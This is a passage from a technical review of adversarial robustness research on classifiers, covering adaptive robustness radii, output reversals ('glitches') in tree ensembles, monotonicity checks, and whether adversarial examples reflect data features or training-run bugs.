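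Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, so the underlying classes could be closer together than measured, or overlap. Such cases must be rare, though, since none appeared among the CIFAR-10 test images. They also note that these datasets are carefully curated and that real tasks may be messier. Grades near an admission cut-off are one example.

### Letting the radius follow the data

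A single radius ε can't suit every input when classes are close together in one part of the input space and far apart in another. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that the required radius should vary, so that a model keeps its prediction constant around an input exactly as far as an ideal classifier would.

Chowdhury and Urner first work out how much accuracy a classifier can lose when it must be robust within a fixed radius r. If at most 1% of the data lie within r of the ideal classifier's boundary, the best classifier under this requirement makes at most 1 percentage point more errors on unaltered data than the most accurate classifier possible. But they also show that, for some data with well-separated classes, if r is even slightly too large, the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of all inputs.

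A radius can also be too small. In their four-point example, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) on the left belong to different classes and are only 0.2 apart, which limits any uniform radius to 0.1. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) also belong to different classes but are 1.1 apart. A horizontal boundary at height 1 stays at least 0.1 from all four points, but on the right it passes 0.1 from the lower point, although it could stay 0.55 away from both.

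Chowdhury and Urner set each example's radius to a constant c times its distance from the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most ½, the balls around two examples with different labels can't overlap, so the requirements never contradict each other. With c = ½, the radius is 0.1 for the two points on the left and 0.55 for the two on the right. The horizontal boundary now fails at (1, 0.9), while a boundary that rises to 1.45 on the right can meet the requirements at all four points.

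With this radius, no ball contains a training point with a different label from the example at its centre, so a violation inside the ball can never be anticipated in Chandra and colleagues' sense. Their rule finds violations first and then discards those that could be anticipated from nearby labels, whereas the adaptive radius excludes them before the search. The adaptive radius also avoids most empty-ball cases, because it always depends on the nearest example of another class, however far away.

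But using the adaptive radius means assuming that a label remains valid across a region with no data. In the five-point example, the nearest points with different labels are 0.4 and 0.7, so c = ½ gives each a radius of 0.15. The boundary then has to lie at exactly 0.55, and the model's switch at 0.6946 counts as a fault, although it fits the data as well as a switch at 0.55 would. A smaller c requires assuming less. The model's switch is acceptable if c is below about 0.018, but the data don't determine which value of c is right.

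The assumption has more serious consequences for images. Yang and colleagues report that the average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of another class is 0.479. With c = ½, the model would have to withstand changes of about 61/255 to every colour value, nearly eight times the usual limit. Changes that large are easy to see and could alter what the picture shows.

Wrong labels cause problems here too, because a mislabelled example shrinks the radius around its neighbours and requires the model to give the wrong answer in a ball around itself. Chowdhury and Urner prove that learning from data expanded in this way still leads to an accurate classifier, but only for a method that copies the nearest example's label, and only if each input has one definite label. The number of examples their proof requires also grows so fast with the number of features that, for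 eight features, one factor in the formula is about 27 million.

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) searches tree ensembles for two inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as a protected attribute, but get opposite predictions. It uses the training data to guide the search, without relying on nearby labels. An unrestricted search often returns inputs unlike any real data. For one digit classifier, it found two meaningless blobs that the model classified as 3 and 8. Varshney and colleagues therefore favour inputs whose feature values are common in the training data, or exclude regions where data are sparse. The search then found a recognisable 3 that the model confidently classified as an 8 after a change to 20 pixels. A person can see that the 8 is wrong, even if no training image is close enough for Chandra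 and colleagues' rule to apply.

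## Do sudden reversals in the output mark real anomalies?

A model's behaviour can look wrong even without nearby labels to compare it with. Suppose the admissions model rejects an applicant with a grade of 8.6, accepts one with 8.65 and rejects one with 8.7, although the three are otherwise identical. A cut-off could explain one change of decision as grades rise, but not a change back so soon afterwards. Chandra and colleagues call such a reversal a glitch, and argue that glitches are better signs of an anomaly than robustness violations.

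### Three points in a row

A glitch consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺. They differ in only one feature, which rises from x⁻ to x and again to x⁺. The output at x is either lower than at both other points or higher than at both. The magnitude of the glitch is

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x⁺) − f(x)|) / ‖x⁺ − x⁻‖,

where f is the model's output. If the three applicants score −1, 1 and −1, both changes are 2 and the outer grades are 0.1 apart, so the magnitude is 20. Because the formula uses the smaller of the two changes, a large rise followed by a negligible fall has a low magnitude.

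A model is monotone in a feature if, as the feature rises, its output either never falls or never rises. A glitch breaks monotonicity because the output moves both ways. If the predicted class changes too, the glitch is also a robustness violation around each of the three points that form it, for any ε large enough to reach from one to the next. An auditor can recognise a glitch without knowing which direction is correct, but a model that consistently gave higher scores for lower grades would have no glitches in that feature.

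A Lipschitz constant limits how large a glitch can be. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the outer points are a distance d apart. The middle point lies between them, so it is within d/2 of at least one of them, and the smaller of the two changes in output is at most L·d/2. Dividing by d gives a magnitude of at most L/2. The function f(x) = L·|x| reaches this limit at the points −1, 0 and 1, where both changes equal L and the outer points are 2 apart.

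A large glitch implies a steep function, but a steep function may have no glitches. For example, f(x) = 1000x has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 but no glitches, because it always increases. If the model predicts one class below zero and the other above, inputs close to zero still have robustness violations.

Tree ensembles have no finite L, because the slope across a single jump is unlimited, so the bound doesn't apply to them. The magnitude of any given glitch is still finite, because its outer points must lie on either side of at least two thresholds and so can't be closer together than the width of the reversal. Suppose the admissions model starts accepting just above 8.62 and stops just above 8.68. Moving the outer grades in towards these thresholds raises the magnitude from 20 to nearly 2/0.06, or about 33, but no further.

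### A patient who could not exist

Chandra and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tree ensemble that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant from measurements of its cell nuclei. One feature, the mean for "concave points", describes how many dents the nuclei's outlines have. As it rises from 0.05069 to 0.05259 and then to 0.0539, with the other 21 features fixed, the predicted chance of malignancy goes from 0.80 to 0.29 to 0.71. With a cut-off of 0.5, the diagnosis changes from malignant to benign and back. The magnitude is about 130 in the feature's own units.

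Three oncologists called this behaviour an anomaly. It is hard to think of a medical reason for the risk to drop by more than half and then mostly recover while one measurement increases by 6%.

The rest of the listed input is less convincing because some of its values are impossible. The standard error of the nuclei's radius is −0.6, but a standard error measures spread and can't be negative. The dataset's "worst" value for each property is the mean of the three largest measurements, so it can't be below the overall mean. Yet the input's worst area, 653.59, is below its mean area of 698.8, and its worst symmetry, 0.19885, is below its mean symmetry of 0.2.

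The negative standard error may be easy to fix. A tree only checks whether a value is above or below its thresholds, which normally lie among the values in the training data. If the lowest threshold for this feature is positive, the model treats −0.6 like any positive number below that threshold, and the solver could have returned one of those instead. The areas are harder to fix, because raising the worst area, lowering the mean area, or doing both would have to close a gap of 45 without crossing a threshold that changes the predictions. Chandra and colleagues don't list the thresholds, so it is unclear whether any possible patient would get the same three predictions. The example shows that the model contains an implausible reversal, but not that the reversal could affect a diagnosis.

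Searches for sensitive features have the same problem. Varshney and colleagues searched a model trained on census data for two people who differed only in sex but got different predictions. An unrestricted search returned an 86-year-old who worked 99 hours a week without pay and had large capital gains and losses. When the search took the training data into account, it returned a 46-year-old who worked 50 hours a week and had no capital gains or losses. Across their tests on two-class models, using the training data reduced the mean distance between the search result and the nearest real example from 0.57 to 0.17.

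Even that search could return odd combinations. In one pair, both people were listed as "female", as "husband" and as having a doctorate, but their education code was 13.500002, where 13 means a bachelor's degree. A search for glitches could use the same methods, but it would also need explicit rules, such as that a standard error can't be negative and that the mean of the three largest values can't be below the overall mean.

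### Finding glitches in a tree ensemble

Chandra and colleagues begin by claiming that if an ensemble has a glitch in some feature, two different trees must compare that feature with two different thresholds, one between x⁻ and x and the other between x and x⁺. All three inputs agree on every other feature, so if no threshold separated x from one of its neighbours, x and that neighbour would reach the same leaf in every tree and get the same output.

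This argument shows that there are two thresholds, but not that they belong to different trees. A single tree can produce a glitch by rejecting grades up to 8.62, accepting higher grades up to 8.68 and rejecting the rest. Two trees are necessary only if no tree tests the feature at more than one threshold. The error doesn't affect the hardness proof below, which needs only the two thresholds.

Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is more than four tests deep. Running the model on a glitch's three points is a quick way to check it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For the proof, they show that a fast glitch finder would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where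 each clause is three conditions joined by "or".

For m clauses, Chandra and colleagues build m pairs of trees. Both trees in a pair test the same clause, and each outputs 1 if it is active and the clause holds. One tree in each pair is active when an additional feature, r, is low, and the other is active when r is high. In between, every tree outputs 0. As r rises, the ensemble's output goes from k to 0 and back to k, where k is the number of clauses that the other features satisfy. The thresholds on r are spaced so that the glitch's magnitude can exceed m only if k equals m, so a glitch that large exists exactly when all the clauses can hold at once.

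Their tool, Vikriti, searches for glitches by translating the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An ordinary robustness search starts from a known input, but here the solver has to find all three. The program is built as follows:

1. Make three copies of the ensemble's variables, one for each unknown input. Each copy has a yes-or-no variable for every threshold test and another variable for every leaf.
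2. Require consistent answers within each copy. For example, a grade that is at most 8.5 must also be at most 8.7, and every tree must end at exactly one leaf.
3. Require the three inputs to agree on every feature except one, and put them in increasing order of that feature.
4. Require the output to reverse, and both changes to be at least the chosen magnitude times the distance between the outer points.

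In the fourth step, the printed program requires the outer inputs to fall in one class and the middle input in the other. This condition is stricter than the reversal in the hardness proof, where the output goes from m to 0 to m, because the program puts zero in the same class as positive numbers. Under this condition, a predicted risk that fell from 90% to 60% and returned to 90% wouldn't count as a glitch.

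Chandra and colleagues tested Vikriti on 15 ensembles with between 4 and 1,000 trees. For 14 of them, Vikriti took between 0.006 and 438 seconds to find a glitch with a magnitude above 0.001 in any feature. For the other, the robust 1,000-tree "binary" model, this search reached the time limit of 5,000 seconds. Searching for the largest glitch took longer. Ten of these searches finished, in between 0.013 and 4,459 seconds, and five reached the limit, so those five models may have larger glitches than the ones found. For the ordinary diabetes model, a search in one feature took an average of 0.78 seconds with the commercial optimiser Gurobi and 1,149 seconds with the logic solver Z3. Z3 did not finish for any feature on ten of the 15 models.

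Chandra and colleagues conclude that glitches are widespread and often large. All 15 models had at least one at a threshold of 0.001, but that threshold is very low. They scaled every feature between 0 and 1, so a reversal that spans a feature's whole range counts as a glitch if the output changes by over 0.001 in each direction. At this threshold, the search finds almost any reversal that changes the class, whether or not it is sudden.

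The reported magnitudes are also hard to interpret. The largest one listed for a breast cancer model with 22 features, apparently the model in the medical example, is 0.1. The example's magnitude must be at least 0.42, because its smaller change is 0.42 and the outer points can be at most 1 apart on the scaled features. The search timed out, so 0.1 may not be the maximum, but it is odd that the result is smaller than the magnitude of a glitch already found. The objective printed for this search also doesn't maximise the ratio of the smaller change to the width. It subtracts α times the width from the smaller change and lets the solver choose α, which favours large changes over sudden ones.

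### Glitches near real inputs

Chandra and colleagues also searched for glitches in the ε-balls around the test points they had used to count robustness violations. Each search took less than a second. They found 177 glitches, compared with 5,440 violations. Of those violations, 824 were unanticipated because the nearby training labels all agreed. The table also shows how many of 10,000 random samples from the whole input space had non-monotone output, and how many features had a glitch with a magnitude above 0.001 anywhere.

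| Model | Unanticipated violations near test points | Glitches near test points | Random samples with non-monotone output | Features with a glitch anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 10 | 1 | 5% | 1 of 8 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 16 | 1 | 16% | 3 of 8 |
| Diabetes, robust | 2 | 23 | 22% | 6 of 8 |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 2 | 15 | 35% | 8 of 8 |
| ijcnn1, robust | 137 | 34 | 9% | 12 of 22 |
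| ijcnn1, ordinary | 217 | 31 | 10% | 12 of 22 |
| Webspam, robust | 333 | 0 | 15% | 68 of 76 |
| Webspam, ordinary | 96 | 72 | 6% | 98 of 99 |
| "Binary", robust | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 254 of about 370 |
| "Binary", ordinary | 11 | 0 | 0.6% | 249 of 357 |

Glitches are rarer than violations because a glitch also has to break monotonicity, as Chandra and colleagues explain, but rarity doesn't make a glitch more likely to be an anomaly. To show that it is more likely, someone would have to check whether the model is wrong more often at glitches than at other violations. The only such check is the oncologists' opinion of one example.

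The two counts also rank the models differently. The robust webspam model has the most unanticipated violations and no glitches, while the robust diabetes model has only 2 unanticipated violations but 23 glitches. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two counts is only about 0.26. Both counts depend on ε, which varies from model to model, and the violation counts have the problems described earlier. But if both measures detected the same anomalies, the correlation should be higher.

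If the local search used the program as printed, every glitch contains inputs of both classes, so any ε-ball with a glitch also has a violation. In the robust diabetes model, only three violations are unanticipated or inconclusive. The rest are anticipated because nearby training points have different labels. If the search also counted at most one glitch per test point, at least 20 of this model's 23 glitches lie in balls with anticipated violations. The same reasoning gives at least 12 of 15 for the ordinary diabetes model. Under these assumptions, an auditor who discarded anticipated violations would also discard most of the glitches in both models.

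Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches arise where the model had too little training data, though they haven't tested this. The diabetes results suggest another possible cause. If a ball contains patients with both diagnoses, the trees may have fitted individual noisy labels, such as a positive case between two negative ones. The model would then follow its training data closely and still have a glitch that a doctor would reject. Naik and colleagues provide related evidence. They found that regularisation, which penalises a model for being too complex, reduced the number of regions where changing a chosen set of features greatly changes an ensemble's output. However, they counted every region where at least one such change made a large difference, so their count includes ordinary cut-offs as well as reversals.

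The last column of the table shows that whether a search finds glitches depends on the region searched. The robust webspam model has glitches in 68 of its 76 features, but none in the balls around 7,600 sampled test points. The ordinary "binary" model has them in 249 features, but none near 35,700 points. These glitches may lie far from any real input, or may be too wide to fit inside a ball of radius 0.004. Either way, the wider search gives little information about how often a user would encounter one.

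Robust training had no consistent effect on local glitches. At an ε of 0.004, the robust webspam model had none and the ordinary one had 72, but the robust ijcnn1 model had 34 and the ordinary one had 31.

### Reversals that belong there

Some real relationships reverse. Body temperature is dangerous when very low or very high, so a good model of medical risk should give a high output at 34 °C, a low one at 37 °C and a high one at 41 °C. These three points satisfy the definition of a glitch, and on scaled features the glitch's magnitude could easily exceed 0.001. Restricting the search to a small ball excludes wide reversals like this, because the outer points can be at most 2ε apart. The restriction works when ε is 0.004 but not for the robust breast cancer model, where ε is 0.278 and the ball can cover more than half of a feature's range.

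A reversal can also be meaningless if a feature's numbers are only codes. Suppose a lender records renting as 1, owning a home outright as 2 and having a mortgage as 3. A model that predicts a lower risk of default for 2 than for 1 or 3 has a glitch in this feature, but the order of the codes is arbitrary, and a different numbering would remove the glitch.

Chandra and colleagues inspected non-monotone samples by hand and found that many were expected. They knew of no tool that checks for violations of monotonicity, let alone one that separates expected violations from unexpected ones.

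If the output should only rise, or only fall, as a feature rises, a developer can prevent glitches in that feature instead of searching for them. Standard tree-ensemble libraries let the developer impose this as a constraint, which they enforce by rejecting splits that would break it and by limiting the values of the leaves.

How much accuracy a model loses under such a constraint is also evidence about whether the reversals were useful. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models of loan default and bankruptcy on five public datasets, using three libraries. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a random borrower who defaults a higher risk than a random borrower who repays. Constraints reduced AUC by roughly 0 to 2.9% in relative terms. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets, and often indistinguishable from zero,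 but it was around 2–3% on smaller datasets where many features had constraints.

So on the large datasets, any reversals in the constrained features contributed almost nothing to the ranking of borrowers. This supports treating glitches in those features as faults. But Koklev constrained only features whose direction was clear from economic reasoning and earlier research, so the result doesn't extend to a feature such as a borrower's age, where both the youngest and the oldest might be at higher risk. The average loss could also be small even if a reversal was correct for a few borrowers.

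Later work also offers a way to prove that a model is monotone. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines a 100-tree model that predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground spread sideways. The model's score should never fall as peak ground acceleration rises. A solver took 480 seconds to check this directly by comparing the whole ensemble at two unknown inputs. The ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so it can't fall if no tree's output falls as the feature rises. Using this faster method, the solver checked each tree separately in under a second, and all 100 passed, which proves that the model has no glitch in that feature.

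If every tree passes the check, the ensemble is monotone, but an ensemble can also be monotone when some of its trees fail. For example, if one tree's output falls by 1 at a threshold and another's rises by 2 at the same threshold, the first tree fails but the ensemble's output rises by 1. When an ordinary ensemble fails the tree-by-tree check, only a search over the whole ensemble can determine whether it is monotone.

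Even a proof that a model is monotonic in every feature wouldn't rule out reversals that involve several features at once. Suppose a bank lends up to an applicant's income, rounded down to the nearest £10,000. An applicant who asks for exactly their income is accepted at £30,000, rejected at £35,000 because the limit is still £30,000, and accepted again at £40,000. Increasing income alone never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and increasing the requested amount alone never turns a rejection into an acceptance, so there is no glitch in either feature. The decisions reverse only when both rise together. Varshney and colleagues' search can change up to five features at once, but it compares two inputs rather than three, so it can't distinguish a reversal from a single cut-off.

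An audit that looks only for glitches also misses errors that involve no reversal, such as a misplaced cut-off. If the admissions model put its cut-off at 8.3 instead of 8.5, it would wrongly accept everyone in between, but its output would still never fall as the grade rose. Comparing decisions with the school's rule would reveal this error, and a robustness search would at least find the flip at 8.3. Glitches and robustness violations are therefore different kinds of evidence.

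For neural networks, the evidence so far is mostly theoretical. Chandra and colleagues mention promising early results but give no figures. The L/2 bound applies to networks with a known Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 1, the gap between two class scores can change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so a glitch in that gap has a magnitude of at most about 0.71. The bound isn't useful for a network whose constant is large or unknown, and finding that network's glitches would require a search like Vikriti's.

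## Does a failure reflect the data or a quirk of one trained model?

A flip may occur because the model learned a real but fragile pattern from its training data, in which case a second model trained on the same data would probably fail on the same input. It may also be an accident of one training run. For images, nearby labelled examples rarely help distinguish the two causes, because the ε-ball around an image almost always contains no other labelled images. Researchers have therefore trained more models and compared them.

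### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes coded as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model that shows how such features can matter. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. The sign of a single number gives the right class only 54% of the time, but the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.2 towards the other class reverses the means,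 and the sign of the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

To find out whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a wrong target class, such as "frog".
2. Attack an ordinary network until it classifies the image as a frog. To a person, the image still shows a dog.
3. Label the altered image "frog" and put it in a new training set.
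4. Train a fresh network on the new set alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

With random target classes, the fresh network correctly classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The attacks must therefore have added something that helps to recognise real images of the target classes.

The network might have learned from faint traces of ordinary, visible frog features. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target experiment. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which each class had a fixed target, so all dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs frogs and fail the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which visible traces can't easily explain.

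Fragile patterns would also explain why an attack on one network often works on others, since separately trained networks can learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples without these patterns. The method attacks a network f while using ten other networks, trained from different random starts, as a check. At each step it lowers the sum

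L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class),

where L is the loss and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the others on the right one.

With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the method made f predict the target class for 98.6% of images. A newly trained network gave the same wrong answer for 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% of ordinary PGD examples. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on the non-transferring examples classified 2.5% of normal test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples. The first network had learned to match visible content to the assigned labels, so it labelled dogs as frogs.

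These examples are adversarial bugs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such bugs don't contradict the earlier result. They had claimed only that the fragile patterns would remain if bugs were removed, not that every adversarial example comes from a useful pattern. They also argue that networks trained on the relabelled images rely more on fragile patterns than on visible content. Nakkiran's figures support this for Euclidean attacks but not for ℓ∞ attacks. With Euclidean attacks, 33.2% of answers on test images followed the fragile patterns and 27.3% followed the visible content. With ℓ∞ attacks, 23.7% followed the fragile patterns and 40.4% followed the visible content.

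A bug can still have a cause in the training data. In another of Nakkiran's experiments, a network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted almost all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. The fault came from memorising the wrong labels, which were specific to this training set rather than a property of black and white images in general.

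### Comparing a model with retrained copies

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned the idea of transfer into a score for individual adversarial examples. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average the copies' class probabilities. The score measures how far this average moves between the original image x and the adversarial image x′:

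score = JS(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) / ρ.

Here f̄ is the copies' average output, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between f̄'s outputs for two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the class the attacker wanted. Dividing by ρ corrects for the larger distances that more confident networks produce.

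A score near 0 means the copies hardly respond to the attack, so the example is a bug of the attacked network. A score near 1 means their output changes as much as it would between two real images of different classes, such as a dog and a frog. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack has altered patterns in the data.

They report the share of successful attacks with scores below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The table uses 0.10 as the cut-off for a bug. The networks are ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack is 100-step PGD with a chosen target class.

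| ε | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: bugs among successful attacks | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
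| 16/255 | 0.7% | not reported | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, the share of bugs falls from 64% to almost nothing as ε grows. The bugs must still be there, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Nakkiran's method also found non-transferring examples for nearly every image at 8/255. PGD seldom ends at one when ε is that large, because the gradient leads it towards patterns that all the networks have learned. The score therefore describes the examples that a particular attack finds, and is weak evidence of what else is in the ball.

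At 8/255, bugs account for 37% of the adversarially trained network's failures. The attack succeeds much less often on this network, and the network's fragile patterns are harder to alter, so bugs make up more of the few failures that remain. The higher share doesn't mean that adversarial training creates bugs. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the corresponding share was only 9%.

Other work suggests that adversarially trained models share many of their failures with other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks designed on adversarially trained models transfer to other models better than attacks designed on ordinary ones. That study used an ε of 16, and at that size three quarters of the successful attacks in the table aren't bugs, so its result is compatible with the table's.

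### Bugs sit in narrow dips

Bugs also differ from other adversarial examples in how the network behaves around them. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples with ε = 16/255, then randomly flipped and cropped them, rotated them by up to 2 degrees and varied their colours, as they had done with the training images. The network still gave ordinary PGD examples the attacker's label 95% of the time. It gave examples made with Nakkiran's method that label only 4% of the time, and the original label 86% of the time.

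They also plotted the loss for the attacker's label along two random directions. The loss formed a sharp dip around a bug, so a small move in either direction took the image out of the region where the attack worked. The loss curved about as gently around a high-scoring adversarial example as around a normal image. These plots showed individual examples, so the augmentation test is the stronger evidence.

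Even that test probably exaggerates the contrast. Nakkiran's method rewards changes that make the other networks more certain of the correct class, so it may strengthen the original class's patterns in the image and make the image more likely to return to its original label. Crawford and colleagues don't report the same test for low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD found.

If bugs are usually this narrow, random noise and CLEVER's sampled gradients will tend to miss them. Checking whether a prediction stays the same after a slight crop or rotation should detect them better, provided someone has already altered the image. The same check would miss most feature-based examples.

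Ordinary attacks can end at points that look very stable. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, followed PGD on CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and measured how sharply the loss curved with respect to the network's last-layer weights. This sharpness peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the attack moved to where the network was confidently wrong. But the measure depends heavily on confidence, because it contains the sum of p(1 − p) over the class probabilities p. That sum is 0.5 for two equally likely classes and about 0.02 when one class has 99%. The measure would therefore be low at any confident prediction, even one inside a narrow dip.

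### Why sharpness-aware minimization removes mainly bugs

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that developers normally use to improve accuracy on unaltered data. At each step it finds a small change to the network's weights that sharply raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that worse setting. This trains the network to work well across a range of nearby weights. SAM never alters the training images to attack the network.

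Zhang and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) improves robustness to small attacks. On CIFAR-10 images adversarially altered by a Euclidean distance of up to 32/255, accuracy rose from 31.7% with ordinary training to 51.8% with SAM, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed near 94.5%. Adversarial training reached 84.8% under the same attack but only 89.2% on unaltered images.

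Their explanation is that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features, which they prove for the simple model above. Crawford and colleagues disagree. They measured the smallest change needed to alter the patterns that the copies share. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.013 per colour value (about 3/255) for both ordinary training and SAM, and 0.051 for adversarial training. The theory predicts only a small effect when the weight changes are small, so this test might not detect it, but SAM showed no sign of the large gain that adversarial training brings.

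SAM did reduce the quantity in the table, which is the bug share multiplied by the share of test images that the network got wrong under attack. The figures are approximate because the network would have misclassified a few of those images even without the attack.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Failures that are bugs, as a share of all images | Other failures, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
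| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | Ordinary | 22% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | SAM | 6% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | Ordinary | 38% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | SAM | 15% | 78% |
| SVHN, 3/255 | Ordinary | 18% | 34% |
| SVHN, 3/255 | SAM | 0.1% | 36% |

Bugs fell sharply in every case, and other failures rose. At 3/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack mostly produced a feature-based example instead, and accuracy under attack was still only 7.5%.

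A plausible reason is that a bug depends on the exact weights of one network, whereas a useful pattern works across many sets of weights. Training for a range of weights therefore penalises bugs and keeps useful patterns. Zhang and colleagues also link changes in weights to changes in inputs. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a small change to either one shifts Wx slightly, so later layers that tolerate one kind of shift may also tolerate the other.

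Flatness alone can't be the cause, though. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a positive constant, which kept the loss nearly flat over a longer stretch of an attack. But scaling all the class scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class still flips at the same points.

### A cut-off on a continuous scale

Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuum, so any cut-off between them is a choice. At ε = 1/255, the share of bugs for the ordinary network is 64% with a cut-off of 0.10, 51% with 0.05 and 23% with 0.01.

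Even a cut-off of 0.10 is strict, as a two-class example shows. Suppose the copies give the original image's class a 95% probability on average, and are equally confident about unaltered images of the other class. An attack that lowers the 95% to 90% already gives a score of about 0.10, and one that lowers it to 50% gives 0.54. If an attack has no effect on three copies but completely switches the fourth's prediction, the score is about 0.32. Many examples above the cut-off may therefore leave most of the copies' predictions unchanged.

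The score also assumes that copies trained from different starts learn the same patterns. This seems reasonable for convolutional networks, whose decision boundaries tend to be similar across runs, but Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail where results vary a lot between runs. The copies can also all share a fault, such as memorising the same wrong label, and the resulting failure could transfer between them and look like a real pattern.

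A real pattern in the data may matter for only one way of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built images containing only the non-robust features of a network trained on labels. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a new network trained on these images and their labels reached 65% of the accuracy that the original images gave. With contrastive learning, which learns from images without labels, the figure was 7%. Robust features gave 88% with supervised learning and 78% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised learning. Extracting the features from supervised networks favours supervised learning, but the result still shows that a pattern can be in the data without being one that every learner would use.

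A developer also can't remove these patterns just by cleaning the images. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set containing mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on such a set, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks were bugs, so the ordinary network had apparently learned fragile patterns again.

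### Superposition as a rival explanation

On the superposition account, adversarial examples arise from the way networks store information. A network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal values. Twenty internal values allow only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store 100 concepts if their directions overlap. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. Normal images contain few concepts at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can make it add up. If 50 concepts each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 raises "frog" by 1.

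In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small networks that pass 100 features through 20 internal units. Networks with more overlap between features were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis couldn't directly control superposition in a real network, so they don't know how much it contributes to such a network's vulnerability.

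*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) has the most important result for this dispute. It uses an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so the right answer is known after any change to the input. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, but attacks succeeded when it had fewer. Only 5% of attacks transferred to a network trained from another random start if the inputs were independent. When the inputs were strongly correlated, separate networks arranged their classes almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

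In the correlated case, retrained copies would mostly fail together, so Crawford and colleagues' score would count the failures as caused by patterns in the data. Yet a network with enough dimensions learns the task without those failures. The directions overlap because the network compresses what it stores, and the data determine how they overlap. In the uncorrelated case, the same mechanism would produce mostly bugs. Transfer shows whether networks share a weakness, but it isn't enough to identify the cause.

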